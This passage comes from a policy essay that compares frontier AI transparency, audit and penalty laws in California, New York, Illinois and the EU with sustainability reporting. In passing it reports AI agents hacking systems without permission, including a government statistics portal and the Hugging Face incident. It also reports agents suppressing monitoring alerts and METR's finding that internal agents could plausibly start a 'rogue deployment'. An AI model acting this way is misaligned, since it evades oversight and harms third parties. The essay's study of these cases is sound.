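- What targets has the company set for safety, audit results or AI incidents?

The draft creates no new standard. None of the main sustainability standards has a topic for AI, but all of them allow or require companies to report on other matters they consider material. For example, a company under the CSRD that considers AI material must write its own disclosure about it. Partnership on AI offers a list of what to include.

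According to the draft, regulators, business customers, insurers and safety researchers are the main readers of system cards, while investors and civil society are secondary readers. Company-level reports on AI would therefore serve investors and civil society, whom system cards serve badly. Under the draft, companies should ignore any requirement that would produce immaterial information, which keeps reports short but leaves each company to judge what matters. The draft also acknowledges that metrics for AI are at an early stage and that many of AI's effects don't suit numerical measurement.

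### How the American laws came about

In September 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom of California vetoed SB 1047. The bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, and it would have let the state sue them over serious harm. A think tank's review of the bills that followed (Carnegie Endowment, 2025) reported that several states had moved from liability towards published safety protocols.

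Newsom also convened a group of experts, who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) and recommended an approach they called "trust but verify". State senator Scott Wiener, who had also written SB 1047, then rewrote a smaller bill, SB 53, to follow their advice, and announced the change in July 2025 in *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*. Even this bill lost some of its safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied against them, according to *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025). Newsom signed it in September 2025.

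New York's RAISE Act had a similar history. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 after cutting back the text that legislators had passed in the summer. Andrews, in *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, attributes the changes to a conflict between pressure from technology companies and the sponsors' wish for stronger rules. In both states, the final law required little that the more careful developers weren't already doing. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of American and foreign rules up to June 2026 by the think tank CSIS, found that modest state bills that mirrored industry practice passed, while the strictest ones failed.

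### What developers must publish

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its heavier duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

A large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI*, a law firm's summary, adds that the framework must cover the security of unreleased model weights and the company's internal use of its models. The developer must review the framework every year and, if it makes a material change, publish the new version and a justification within 30 days.

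Every frontier developer must also publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model or substantially modifies an existing one. The basic version only covers matters such as the model's intended uses, languages and restrictions. Large developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments, the results, and how much outside evaluators were involved. A system card can serve as the transparency report if it contains this information.

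The law defines catastrophe narrowly, as a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion of damage. The incident must also happen in one of a few ways, such as a model helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. The summary therefore doesn't have to cover a chatbot's effects on mental health or its political bias, although Anthropic covers both voluntarily.

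RAISE, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires nearly the same documents from nearly the same companies. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, it too requires a basic transparency report from all frontier developers and a framework from large ones. Illinois followed with SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on 6 July 2026. KPMG's *State AI Safety Laws* describes it as based on the other two, but with yearly outside audits added for large developers.

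The EU AI Act covers more models than California's law. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Developers of such models must test them, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Developers of all general-purpose models must publish a summary of the training content, one of the subjects on which the Foundation Model Transparency Index found disclosure weakest. They must also write technical documentation, although some open-source models are exempt from this. These duties began on 2 August 2025 for new models, and the European Commission could enforce them a year later. Developers of older models have until August 2027 to comply.

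The Act states these duties in general terms, so the Commission had independent experts draft a Code of Practice with the details, which was published in July 2025. Signing is optional, but a developer that signs has a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign, though both must still comply with the Act.

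Under the safety chapter, a developer writes a framework and a report on each model with systemic risk and sends both to the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models. The developer has to publish only summaries, and only when this is necessary to assess or reduce the risks.

| Law | When it applies | What the public sees | What goes to regulators |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | From 1 January 2026 | Safety framework; transparency report with each new frontier model | Summaries of risks from internal use; incident reports |
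| New York RAISE Act | From 1 January 2027 | Much the same documents as in California | Incident reports, within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | Signed 6 July 2026; audits begin in 2028 | Safety protocols, including risk assessments | Incident reports |
| EU AI Act and Code of Practice | From 2 August 2025 for new models | Summary of training content; sometimes summaries of the framework and model report | Technical documentation on request; full framework and model reports; incident reports |

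Few other countries have anything comparable. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026) assessed how ready 24 countries were to govern frontier AI. Fewer than 30 percent had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

### What only regulators see

California requires developers to publish documents when they release a model. They report on models they use internally to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally in a summary every three months. The public therefore gets no regular account of unreleased models such as those OpenAI and Anthropic employees described to Axios.

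There are good reasons to keep some of this confidential, since a detailed account of how a company monitors its internal models could help people evade the monitoring, or the models themselves if they read it. But when American factories reported their emissions only to the EPA, the reporting had no detectable effect on those emissions, and the Office of Emergency Services can't use the contents of a summary as grounds to stop a company from using a model.

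A developer may redact its published documents to protect trade secrets, security or public safety. It must then describe what kind of information it removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the original for five years. This rule makes selective disclosure harder, because readers can at least see that the company is withholding something.

Incident reports are confidential too. A developer in California has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. New York will allow 72 hours, and the EU's Code sets deadlines of two to 15 days depending on the harm. Each regulator may learn only about the cases reported to it. *New York Could Share Frontier AI Safety Reports Nationwide Without New Legislation* (Narayan, 2026) proposes that states exchange their confidential reports through a platform that financial regulators already use.

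California's definition of a critical incident is narrow, mostly requiring death, injury or a catastrophic risk that has materialised. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The definition may well exclude incidents like the one in Australia, where an OpenAI agent entered a government statistics portal without permission but harmed nobody.

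### The first year of SB 53

Before SB 53 took effect, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025) warned that the law gave the state no systematic way to check whether developers complied. The advocacy group expected enforcement to depend on news reports, whistleblowers and the Attorney General's suspicions. So far the group has been mostly right. The complaints about GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing risk tiers came from outsiders who read OpenAI's documents, and the state sued OpenAI over an attack that had already been reported around the world.

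*Trust but Verify* (2026), a report for the Carnegie Endowment by lead writer Scott Singer and others, takes a more favourable view, treating SB 53 as a way to gather evidence. Governments may lock in bad rules if they regulate AI too early, but waiting may leave people exposed to serious harm. A reporting law lets governments learn more first, because companies can design their own safeguards but must disclose their reasons, which officials can then check.

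By that standard, the law had barely begun to work by November 2026, more than ten months after it took effect. Singer and colleagues were still advising California on which companies such rules should cover, how detailed a framework should be, and how officials should sort through incident reports. They called for stronger outside evaluation and for the government to receive enough information about serious incidents. In their account, the law's clearest achievement is that New York and Illinois copied it.

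The report's writers know the subject well, but several have an interest in it. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who had also co-led the California report that proposed "trust but verify", now works for Anthropic. Another writer has joined the Office of Emergency Services, which receives the companies' reports. Some of the writers were also assessing an idea they had proposed themselves.

John Bailey's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, compares the California, New York and Illinois laws and defends their approach. Bailey calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. The institute generally favours markets over regulation, so its support suggests that the idea has fairly broad political appeal.

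Newsom now wants to go further. On 18 November 2026 he released recommendations under which the state, not the companies, would set baseline standards, according to Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026). Companies would have to report more incidents, and the state could order them to shut down a dangerous model in an emergency. These proposals, which are not law, came before the Office of Emergency Services had published its first anonymised summary of incidents, which SB 53 schedules for 2027. The state was therefore planning to strengthen the law in response to public scandals rather than the evidence the law was supposed to collect.

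### Developers, states and the federal government

Some developers are also asking for stricter rules. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026) summarises five principles for AI legislation that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed on 30 November 2026. Companies would have to assess the risks before training a frontier model or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents publicly. They would share sensitive material with regulators or independent evaluators but would not have to publish it. The government could block a model that posed an unacceptable risk. California ties its public reports to releases, and requiring risk assessments before training or internal use would close the gap this leaves.

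Hot Air, a conservative opinion blog, argues that Amodei wants rules that Anthropic's allies would administer and that would slow its competitors. Anthropic does have an interest in a law. It gave its rivals' speed as a reason for weakening its own safety policy, and a law would bind those rivals too. But binding every company is the usual argument for regulating a competitive industry, and a government with the power to stop training could also stop Anthropic's.

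Google DeepMind's chief executive, Demis Hassabis, has suggested a self-regulatory body modelled on the one that oversees American stockbrokers. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Microsoft praised the idea. Ramzanali and Lenhart would prefer Congress to create an expert agency. They also describe how the Trump administration used export controls in June to make Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, then lifted the restriction within weeks after informal negotiations. The federal government can evidently act against a developer without a reporting law, but the public learns little about its reasons.

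The administration has meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. An executive order in December 2025 created a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and in March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome" national standard. Congress had by then already rejected two attempts to override state laws (Hayden 2026, *Patchwork or Consensus*). None of the administration's measures is a statute, and the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues that they can't override state law.

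Lawsuits from xAI and the Justice Department may have contributed to Colorado's decision to replace its 2024 AI Act in May 2026, before any court had ruled on them. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports the group's complaint that the new version drops many important safety and testing requirements. Colorado's law dealt mainly with companies that use AI for decisions such as hiring, rather than with frontier safety reports, but the legislature still cut back an AI mandate before enforcing it, as the EU did with most of the CSRD.

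The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill in the House of Representatives, threatens the state laws more directly. It would stop states from imposing new obligations on developers in risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting, which are the subjects of SB 53, RAISE and SB 315. At a debate in December, a Republican legislator from Utah objected to the bill's three-year bar because "three years is a lifetime in AI". Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, also quotes an industry representative who wanted one standard for all 50 states. One of the bill's sponsors, Lori Trahan, now proposes letting stricter state laws stand, which would make the federal law a minimum.

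A federal law would not necessarily weaken reporting requirements. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the requirements for frontier models in another draft bill, the Great American AI Act, closely followed those in the state laws. All three states also let developers meet certain duties by complying with substantially equivalent federal standards, according to Morrison Foerster's *States Build Regulatory Interoperability into Frontier AI Laws* (2026).

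The federal government currently favors voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. These measures mostly concern how a company governs itself, and a company could adopt all of them without telling the public anything new about its models. Trump called the accord "morally binding", according to NDTV Profit, but nobody can enforce it in court. Tam, in *United States*, contrasts it with several bipartisan bills in Congress that would require audits and incident reports, none of which has passed.

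### Faster than sustainability reporting

GRI issued its first full guidelines in 2000, and the EU's first directive on sustainability reporting followed 14 years later. AI companies made their first commitments to the White House in July 2023. Twenty-six months later, Newsom signed SB 53. If we count from the 2019 proposal for model cards instead, the gap is about six years, still less than half as long as the gap for sustainability reporting.

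Because California moved so quickly, it had much less to draw on than the EU, which wrote its detailed sustainability standards in 2023 after two decades of arguments over what to measure. When Newsom signed SB 53, the Hiroshima questionnaire was less than eight months old and STREAM had been out for only a few weeks. The law therefore lists the topics that a framework must cover and lets the company decide what to write about each. In this respect, SB 53 is more like the EU's loose directive of 2014 than the CSRD.

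But SB 53 goes further than either in one way, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks. European reporting law requires companies to disclose their climate targets but not to meet them. SB 53 also makes it harder to abandon a promise quietly, as many companies did with their 2020 emissions targets. A developer that dropped a safety threshold from its framework would have to publish an explanation within 30 days.

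This design lets the rules change as quickly as the companies' knowledge and uses expertise that few officials have. It also helped the bills pass, because companies find it awkward to oppose a law that requires them to keep their word.

The law may punish developers for making precise promises. Suppose developer A promises to stop using a model internally if it fails a particular test, and developer B promises to "consider appropriate measures". Both models fail, and both companies keep using them. Only A has broken the law, although B was no more careful and told its readers less. A's lawyers will advise it to make vaguer promises in future.

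Because Anthropic has a separate compliance framework, the law already does not cover its more detailed promises. A penalty for broken promises may lead developers to make fewer promises, just as a penalty for hiding bad results can lead some companies to publish nothing.

Newsom's proposed baseline would address this by holding B to a minimum standard that B couldn't write itself. The state would then have to work out what a good minimum is and update it as models improve, a task SB 53 left to the companies. A less ambitious rule, borrowed from STREAM, could require a developer to state before running a test what result would change its decision to release the model. The developer would still choose the threshold, but readers could see how cautious that threshold was, and the developer couldn't change it after seeing the score.

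## Who checks the reports, and what does a misleading one cost?

A developer that announces its threshold in advance still runs the test, writes up the result and decides what to leave out. An outside checker might notice an omission, a poor rating might embarrass the company, and a court might fine it. Companies that publish sustainability reports have faced these pressures for years, so there is some evidence of how well each one works.

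### What assurance adds to a sustainability report

Suppose a company reports 100,000 tonnes of emissions from 40 plants. In a limited engagement, the assurer asks staff how they compiled the figure, checks the addition, compares each plant's emissions with the previous year's and follows up anything odd. In a reasonable engagement, the assurer also tests the company's internal controls, visits a sample of plants and traces their numbers back to meter readings and fuel invoices. A plant that under-records its fuel by the same amount every year would probably pass a limited engagement but fail a reasonable one.

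Neither engagement assesses whether the company's performance is good. When assurance is voluntary, the company chooses what the assurer looks at and pays for the work. It may buy an opinion on its emissions figures but not on its injury figures. The International Federation of Accountants found that 64 percent of the large companies it reviewed had some of their 2021 sustainability information assured, mostly to the limited standard.

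Brian Ballou and three co-authors reported in 2018 that companies with assurance were more likely to restate figures from earlier years. The likely reason is that assurers were catching errors, although companies with messy data may also be more likely to hire an assurer.

Assurers are worse at finding what a company left out. In *Sustainability Reports as Simulacra?* (2013), the management scholar Olivier Boiral examined 23 reports from energy and mining companies that claimed GRI's top grades, A and A+. The plus sign meant that the report had outside assurance. Boiral compared the reports with outside accounts of the same companies and found that they omitted 90 percent of significant negative events. The sample was small, and GRI has since dropped the grades. Omissions are hard to find because an assurer can check each published figure against the company's records but has no list of what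 the company chose to leave out.

The CSRD addressed part of this problem by requiring limited assurance of the whole sustainability statement, including how the company chose its material topics. The Commission was to adopt standards for limited assurance by October 2026 and, if it found this feasible, for the stricter reasonable assurance by October 2028. The directive of February 2026 postponed the first deadline to July 2027 and cancelled the move to reasonable assurance. That move may have been premature, since reasonable assurance would have cost companies a good deal more and few assurers had ever given it on such broad reports. But European companies now have no legal reason to go beyond limited assurance.

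### Who tests AI models, and who pays them

Outside AI testers usually examine the model rather than the developer's report. OpenAI has supported such tests on early versions of its models since GPT-4. For GPT-5, outside teams examined deception, long autonomous tasks, planning for laboratory work and offensive hacking. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, that testers of its o3 model had received both early versions and launch candidates. The testers it named included METR, Apollo Research, Pattern Labs and the American and British government institutes.

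The government institutes run on public money, so they don't need developers' fees. But Britain's institute can't legally require developers to provide a model, so it relies on their cooperation. METR raises money from donors and announced in August 2026 that it had secured commitments of about $71 million in six months.

METR has used its access to reach conclusions that a paid assurer might hesitate to publish about a client. According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR examined the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and private information about how the companies used them. It concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run without any human knowing.

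Most outside testing has been much narrower and has often taken place shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests on the finished model could not have caught the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. It adds that many risks depend on the company's own procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of a model. Apollo had an interest in making this argument, since it was preparing to work inside AI companies, but the argument is sound, because a tester who sees only the final model can't learn what an earlier one did.

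Readers also need to know who the testers were and what the developer let them see. *Audit Cards* (Staufer, Reuel and colleagues, 2025) scored 20 evaluation reports published between 2023 and early 2025, some by developers and some by outside testers. Each report could get 0, 1 or 2 points for how fully it covered nine subjects.

| Subject | Average score out of 2 |
|---|---|
| What the evaluators tested | 1.25 |
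| How they tested it | 1.15 |
| Who the evaluators were | 0.75 |
| What access and resources they had | 0.35 |
| How the company chose and paid them | 0.15 |

Twelve reports gave some details of the evaluators' expertise, but only three covered their background, such as their record of similar work. Seventeen contained nothing about how the evaluators were selected or paid, including every report in the sample by METR, Apollo and the UK institute. The scores measure only what a report disclosed, so a report on an excellent test could score badly. They also predate the closer arrangements of 2026. Still, they show that independent testers could be as uninformative about their own position as the companies they tested.

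### Evaluators inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, OpenAI's Sam Altman matched Anthropic's pledge to let independent evaluators work inside the company with employee-level access. Both companies then negotiated the details. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they worried about trade secrets.

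The resulting arrangements vary a great deal:

| Evaluator | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and company practices | Six staff with office space and employee-like access; Anthropic can redact but not veto findings |
| SecureBio at Anthropic | The chemical and biological weapons chapter of the August Risk Report | Narrow scope; needs approval to publish |
| Apollo at OpenAI | Whether models try to undermine their own controls or those of their successors | Six staff for four months |
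| METR at OpenAI | Alignment and monitoring, focusing on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Two separate assessments |
| Transluce at OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six-week pilot on site |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | How models change during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some publication |

METR's terms at Anthropic come closest to the pledge. Its staff can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the architecture of the models, but they can publicly challenge a redaction without revealing the redacted material. SecureBio's task is closer to ordinary assurance, because it reviews part of a published report. Anthropic argues in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that much of the evidence is too dangerous or commercially sensitive to publish, and that such evaluators can close the resulting gap between what outsiders and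 the company understand.

OpenAI's evaluators have less freedom. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes the company as offering source code, training data and discussions with staff, depending on what each evaluation needs. But in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, objects that only two of the four teams seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. If an employee who isn't on an approved list contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation, which may well deter employees from reporting something awkward.

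Tomek Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside groups that investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI later fired him and two other safety employees. He called Altman's promise "just an awkward overpromise" that OpenAI was quietly abandoning. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, praises OpenAI's choice of evaluators and its decision to invite them voluntarily, but agrees that the pilot falls short of the promise.

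Some of the new terms do correct the omissions in *Audit Cards*. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) says that Apollo's right to explain publicly the conditions and limits of its work is essential to the deal. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the conditions for its staff before they have reported anything. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* includes rules on conflicts of interest and cooling-off periods.

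Independence is harder to judge when the evaluator is also a business partner. Anthropic says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. But the first embedded evaluator it named was the consultancy Accenture, which already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluation. Accenture is large enough to survive losing one client, so it may not strictly be financially dependent on Anthropic. But a group of evaluators argued in an open letter that nobody who does significant other business with a developer should do this work.

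### The new audit laws

Illinois will be the first state to require outside audits. From 1 January 2028, large developers must have an independent auditor check every year whether they follow their safety frameworks, according to the National Law Review. The state's emergency management agency and Attorney General will get the full reports, and the public will get a redacted summary.

The auditor will compare the company's conduct with a framework that the company wrote, so the audit will be easier to pass if the framework is vague. Assurers under the CSRD could at least check a company against the EU's common reporting standards.

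California has instead regulated the auditors. Governor Newsom signed SB 813 and AB 1405 on 9 September 2026, and nine days later he issued an order that brought forward some of their deadlines. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* quotes AB 1405's sponsor, Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, as saying that the industry can't "grade its own homework". The headline overstates the laws, because neither requires a developer to buy an audit.

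AB 1405 covers audits of whether a company's internal controls meet the requirements of state law. A law firm's overview on Mondaq describes its main rules:

- From 1 January 2029, only registered auditors may carry out these audits.
- An auditor may not take a job if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity, and may not review its own earlier work.
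- An audit report must cover whether the company followed its internal safety standards, what it should fix and what the audit could not establish.

The registry is due to open in 2027, though the overview gives both 1 May and 1 December as the deadline. SB 813 adds a voluntary class of state-approved auditors called independent verification organisations. The state must publish its approval criteria by 1 May 2027.

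If someone sues over harm caused by a model, the company's audit under SB 813 is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. Developers may therefore buy audits to reduce their legal risk, which also gives careless developers a reason to look for lenient auditors. The rules on auditor independence will have to prevent them from doing so.

### Why ratings disagree

A reader without time to study a report may rely on a rating instead. ESG rating agencies combine hundreds of facts about a company into one score, which investment funds use to choose shares. *Aggregate Confusion* (Florian Berg, Julian Kölbel and Roberto Rigobon, 2022) compared six leading agencies. The correlation between two agencies' scores ranged from 0.38 to 0.71 and averaged 0.54, compared with 0.92 for credit ratings from Moody's and Standard & Poor's.

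To find out why, they sorted 709 indicators into 64 categories, such as water use and labour practices, and estimated how each agency turned its category scores into an overall rating. They traced the disagreement to three sources:

- **Measurement** accounted for 56 percent. One agency might judge labour practices by staff turnover and another by the number of lawsuits from employees.
- **Scope** accounted for 38 percent. One agency might count lobbying and another ignore it.
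- **Weight** accounted for 6 percent. Two agencies might agree on the facts but differ on how much emissions matter compared with labour practices.

Most of the disagreement was therefore about facts rather than values, which makes it harder for investors to correct. An investor who cares mainly about the climate can adjust the weights, but can't easily tell which agency has measured labour practices correctly. Berg and his co-authors also found that an agency which scored a company well in one category tended to score it well in others. An analyst's general impression of a company may be influencing scores that are supposed to be separate.

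The Future of Life Institute publishes the nearest equivalent for AI developers, the AI Safety Index. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of independent experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators in six areas, including risk assessment, safety frameworks, current harms and plans for controlling AI more capable than people. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. No company got better than a D for its plans to prevent an existential catastrophe.

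The grades measure a company's policies and disclosures, and how convincing the experts find them, rather than how dangerous its models are. The institute relies on public documents and companies' survey answers, such as the one in which OpenAI named its testers. It also campaigns for strict limits on advanced AI, which is one reason it asks about existential risk.

The AI Safety Index differs from the Foundation Model Transparency Index mainly in what it covers. IBM can lead the Transparency Index with a score of 95 without showing that it has any plan for controlling a superhuman system. The two indices have too few companies in common for a correlation between them to mean much, but a developer can already quote whichever result makes it look better, as a company with six ESG ratings can.

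The AI grades also have less influence. A poor ESG rating can exclude a company from funds that hold billions of dollars, whereas a D from the Future of Life Institute mostly brings a developer some bad publicity. But companies also have less reason to game a grade that doesn't affect their income.

### Two greenwashing cases

DWS, the asset management arm of Deutsche Bank, told investors that ESG was part of its "DNA". Its former head of sustainability, Desiree Fixler, alleged that DWS was exaggerating. The SEC found that DWS had not properly carried out parts of its own policy for including ESG factors in investment research. To find this, the SEC only had to compare a published policy with what employees did, not decide how green DWS's funds were. In September 2023 DWS agreed to pay $19 million over the misstatements without admitting or denying the findings. Frankfurt prosecutors fined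 it €25 million in April 2025 because its claims to be a leader in ESG didn't match reality.

The other case involved selective disclosure. Keurig, which makes single-use coffee pods, said in its annual reports for 2019 and 2020 that tests with recycling facilities had confirmed that its pods could be "effectively recycled". It didn't mention that two of the largest recycling companies in the United States doubted that this was commercially feasible and had no plans to accept the pods. In September 2024, also without admitting or denying the findings, Keurig agreed to pay the SEC $1.5 million, which is less than its parent company's sales in an hour.

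The fines were small, but DWS's shares fell by more than 13 percent in one day in August 2021, after news that American authorities were investigating the company. Shareholders barely reacted when companies missed their emissions targets, so they seem to care much more about possible fraud than about poor performance.

### Saying less for fear of trouble

Some companies respond to the risk of a greenwashing case by saying less about the environment, including about their good work, a practice known as greenhushing. In 2022 the climate consultancy South Pole surveyed about 1,200 companies with net-zero targets and found that roughly a quarter didn't intend to publicise them. South Pole sells advice on such targets, and a survey can't establish that fear of penalties was the reason.

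Companies may also keep quiet for other reasons. In 2017 Xavier Font and his co-authors reported that small tourism businesses in England's Peak District mentioned only 30 percent of the sustainable things they did. They had little to fear from regulators and worried more about putting off guests.

Canada provides a clearer example of the effect of fear of legal liability. In June 2024 Parliament passed a law that required companies to support certain environmental claims using an internationally recognised method. Violations could bring fines of up to 3 percent of worldwide revenue. The Pathways Alliance, a group of oil sands producers, immediately removed everything from its website and blamed uncertainty about the law. The public lost access to any accurate information on the site as well as any misleading claims. In November 2025 the government proposed loosening the rule.

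Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts such silence when reporting is voluntary. A frontier developer in California can't clear its website in the same way, because SB 53 makes some reporting compulsory, but it can cut anything the law doesn't require.

### What a false statement about AI safety costs

| Law | False statements it covers | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53, from January 2026 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or, for large developers, about following their own frameworks | $1 million per violation |
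| Illinois SB 315, from January 2027 | Material misrepresentations about catastrophic risk or compliance with a framework | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act, enforceable since August 2026 | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers to the Commission's requests for information | 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

California's maximum penalty of $1 million is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that only just meets the law's $500 million revenue threshold, and far less for the biggest developers. SB 53 also excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer can use this defence when its framework is ambiguous, as OpenAI said its own was in the dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex. The European fine could hurt a developer, but it applies to what the developer tells the Commission, while a misleading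 blog post may fall only under ordinary consumer law.

No developer is known to have paid a penalty under any of these laws. The California Department of Justice's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026) mentions that the office is monitoring the whole industry's compliance with state law. But Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI in November under the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. His claim that OpenAI broke its own policies resembles the case against DWS.

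The state may also recover more money under the older law. Bonta is seeking $2,500 per violation, according to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident*, so the total will depend on what the court counts as a violation. OpenAI would owe $200,000 if the court counted each of 80 incidents, or $2.5 billion if it counted each of a million misled users. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the challenged practices.

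A lawsuit can yield evidence as well as money. CyberScoop's *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) reports the state's complaint that OpenAI answered state subpoenas with blog posts, other public information and a few dozen redacted messages. If the case goes ahead, a judge can order the company to hand over internal records. Those could be used to check AI safety reports, as compulsory fuel records were used to check the electric utilities' claims.

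But the suit may also make developers less candid. Bonta supports his case with OpenAI's own publications, according to the Associated Press. In one of them, OpenAI disclosed that agents inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts. The state is entitled to use such admissions, but lawyers at other developers will notice that OpenAI's openness gave the state material for its case.

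Penalties may also come from the laws that protect investors. In March 2024, the SEC fined two investment advisers a total of $400,000 for exaggerating their use of AI. Those cases were not about safety, but Anthropic's shares are now publicly traded, so American securities law also covers its material statements about safety. If a listed developer published a reassuring test result and withheld a bad one that investors would have wanted to know, the case would look much like Keurig's.

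Published safety standards might also matter in court even if no statute makes them binding. In *Catastrophic Liability*, Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues (2025) point out that American courts judge negligence by what is reasonable, not only by what is common. They cite a 1932 case in which a court found a tugboat owner negligent for not carrying a working radio receiver. Most tugboats had none, but a receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could have saved. A court might similarly ask why a developer skipped a cheap test that a well-known standard recommends.

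No court has yet ruled against a frontier developer on this argument. It also requires an injured person to show that the developer's carelessness caused the harm, so a misleading report that hurts nobody would go unpunished. Kierans and colleagues think good documentation protects a responsible company by showing that it took care. That is probably true if the company did what it wrote down, but if it didn't, the documentation is evidence against it.

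### Testing has moved faster than punishment

Of the three, outside checking is the most advanced in AI. METR's staff can examine unreleased models, talk to the people who train them, and publish findings that Anthropic dislikes. Few sustainability assurers have this much access to a company's operations, and the EU has just abandoned its plan to require more thorough checks from them. But sustainability assurers have professional standards and, under the CSRD, a legal mandate. AI evaluators mostly have contracts that a developer can decline to renew, at least until the Illinois audits begin in 2028.

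Penalties for misleading reports are weaker in AI safety than in sustainability. California banned misleading statements about catastrophic AI risk before anyone had proved in court that a developer had made one, whereas regulators pursued DWS and Keurig mostly under general laws against misleading investors. The state also moved quickly, suing OpenAI four months after the Hugging Face attack. But until a developer is penalized for a misleading safety report, others can only guess how large the penalty would be.

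The most useful evidence may come from employees. Fixler helped expose DWS, and an embedded evaluator with a list of approved contacts is unlikely to hear from someone like her. SB 53 protects certain employees who report serious dangers, according to the law firm Steptoe, and lets them sue if the company retaliates. Once an employee makes an initial case, the developer has to prove it acted lawfully.

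## Where does the comparison fail?

Regulators and researchers caught misleading sustainability reports by comparing them with other evidence, such as fuel records. Some claims in AI safety reports can be checked the same way, but the most important one, that a model is unlikely to cause a catastrophe, can't be.

### Measuring carbon and measuring risk

A company calculates its emissions by multiplying the amount of each activity by an emission factor, which is the amount of greenhouse gas that one unit of the activity releases. If a delivery firm's vans burn 1 million litres of diesel in a year, and each litre releases about 2.7 kilograms of carbon dioxide, the vans emit about 2,700 tonnes. The firm does the same for its electricity and heating, and adds up the results. Accountants convert other gases into the amount of carbon dioxide that would cause similar warming. A tonne of methane,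 for example, counts as roughly 28 tonnes of carbon dioxide when warming is compared over a century.

The method works because a litre of diesel contains nearly the same amount of carbon wherever it burns. It works less well for suppliers, whose emissions a company often estimates from how much it spends with them. Even then, another accountant can see which factor the company used and redo the calculation.

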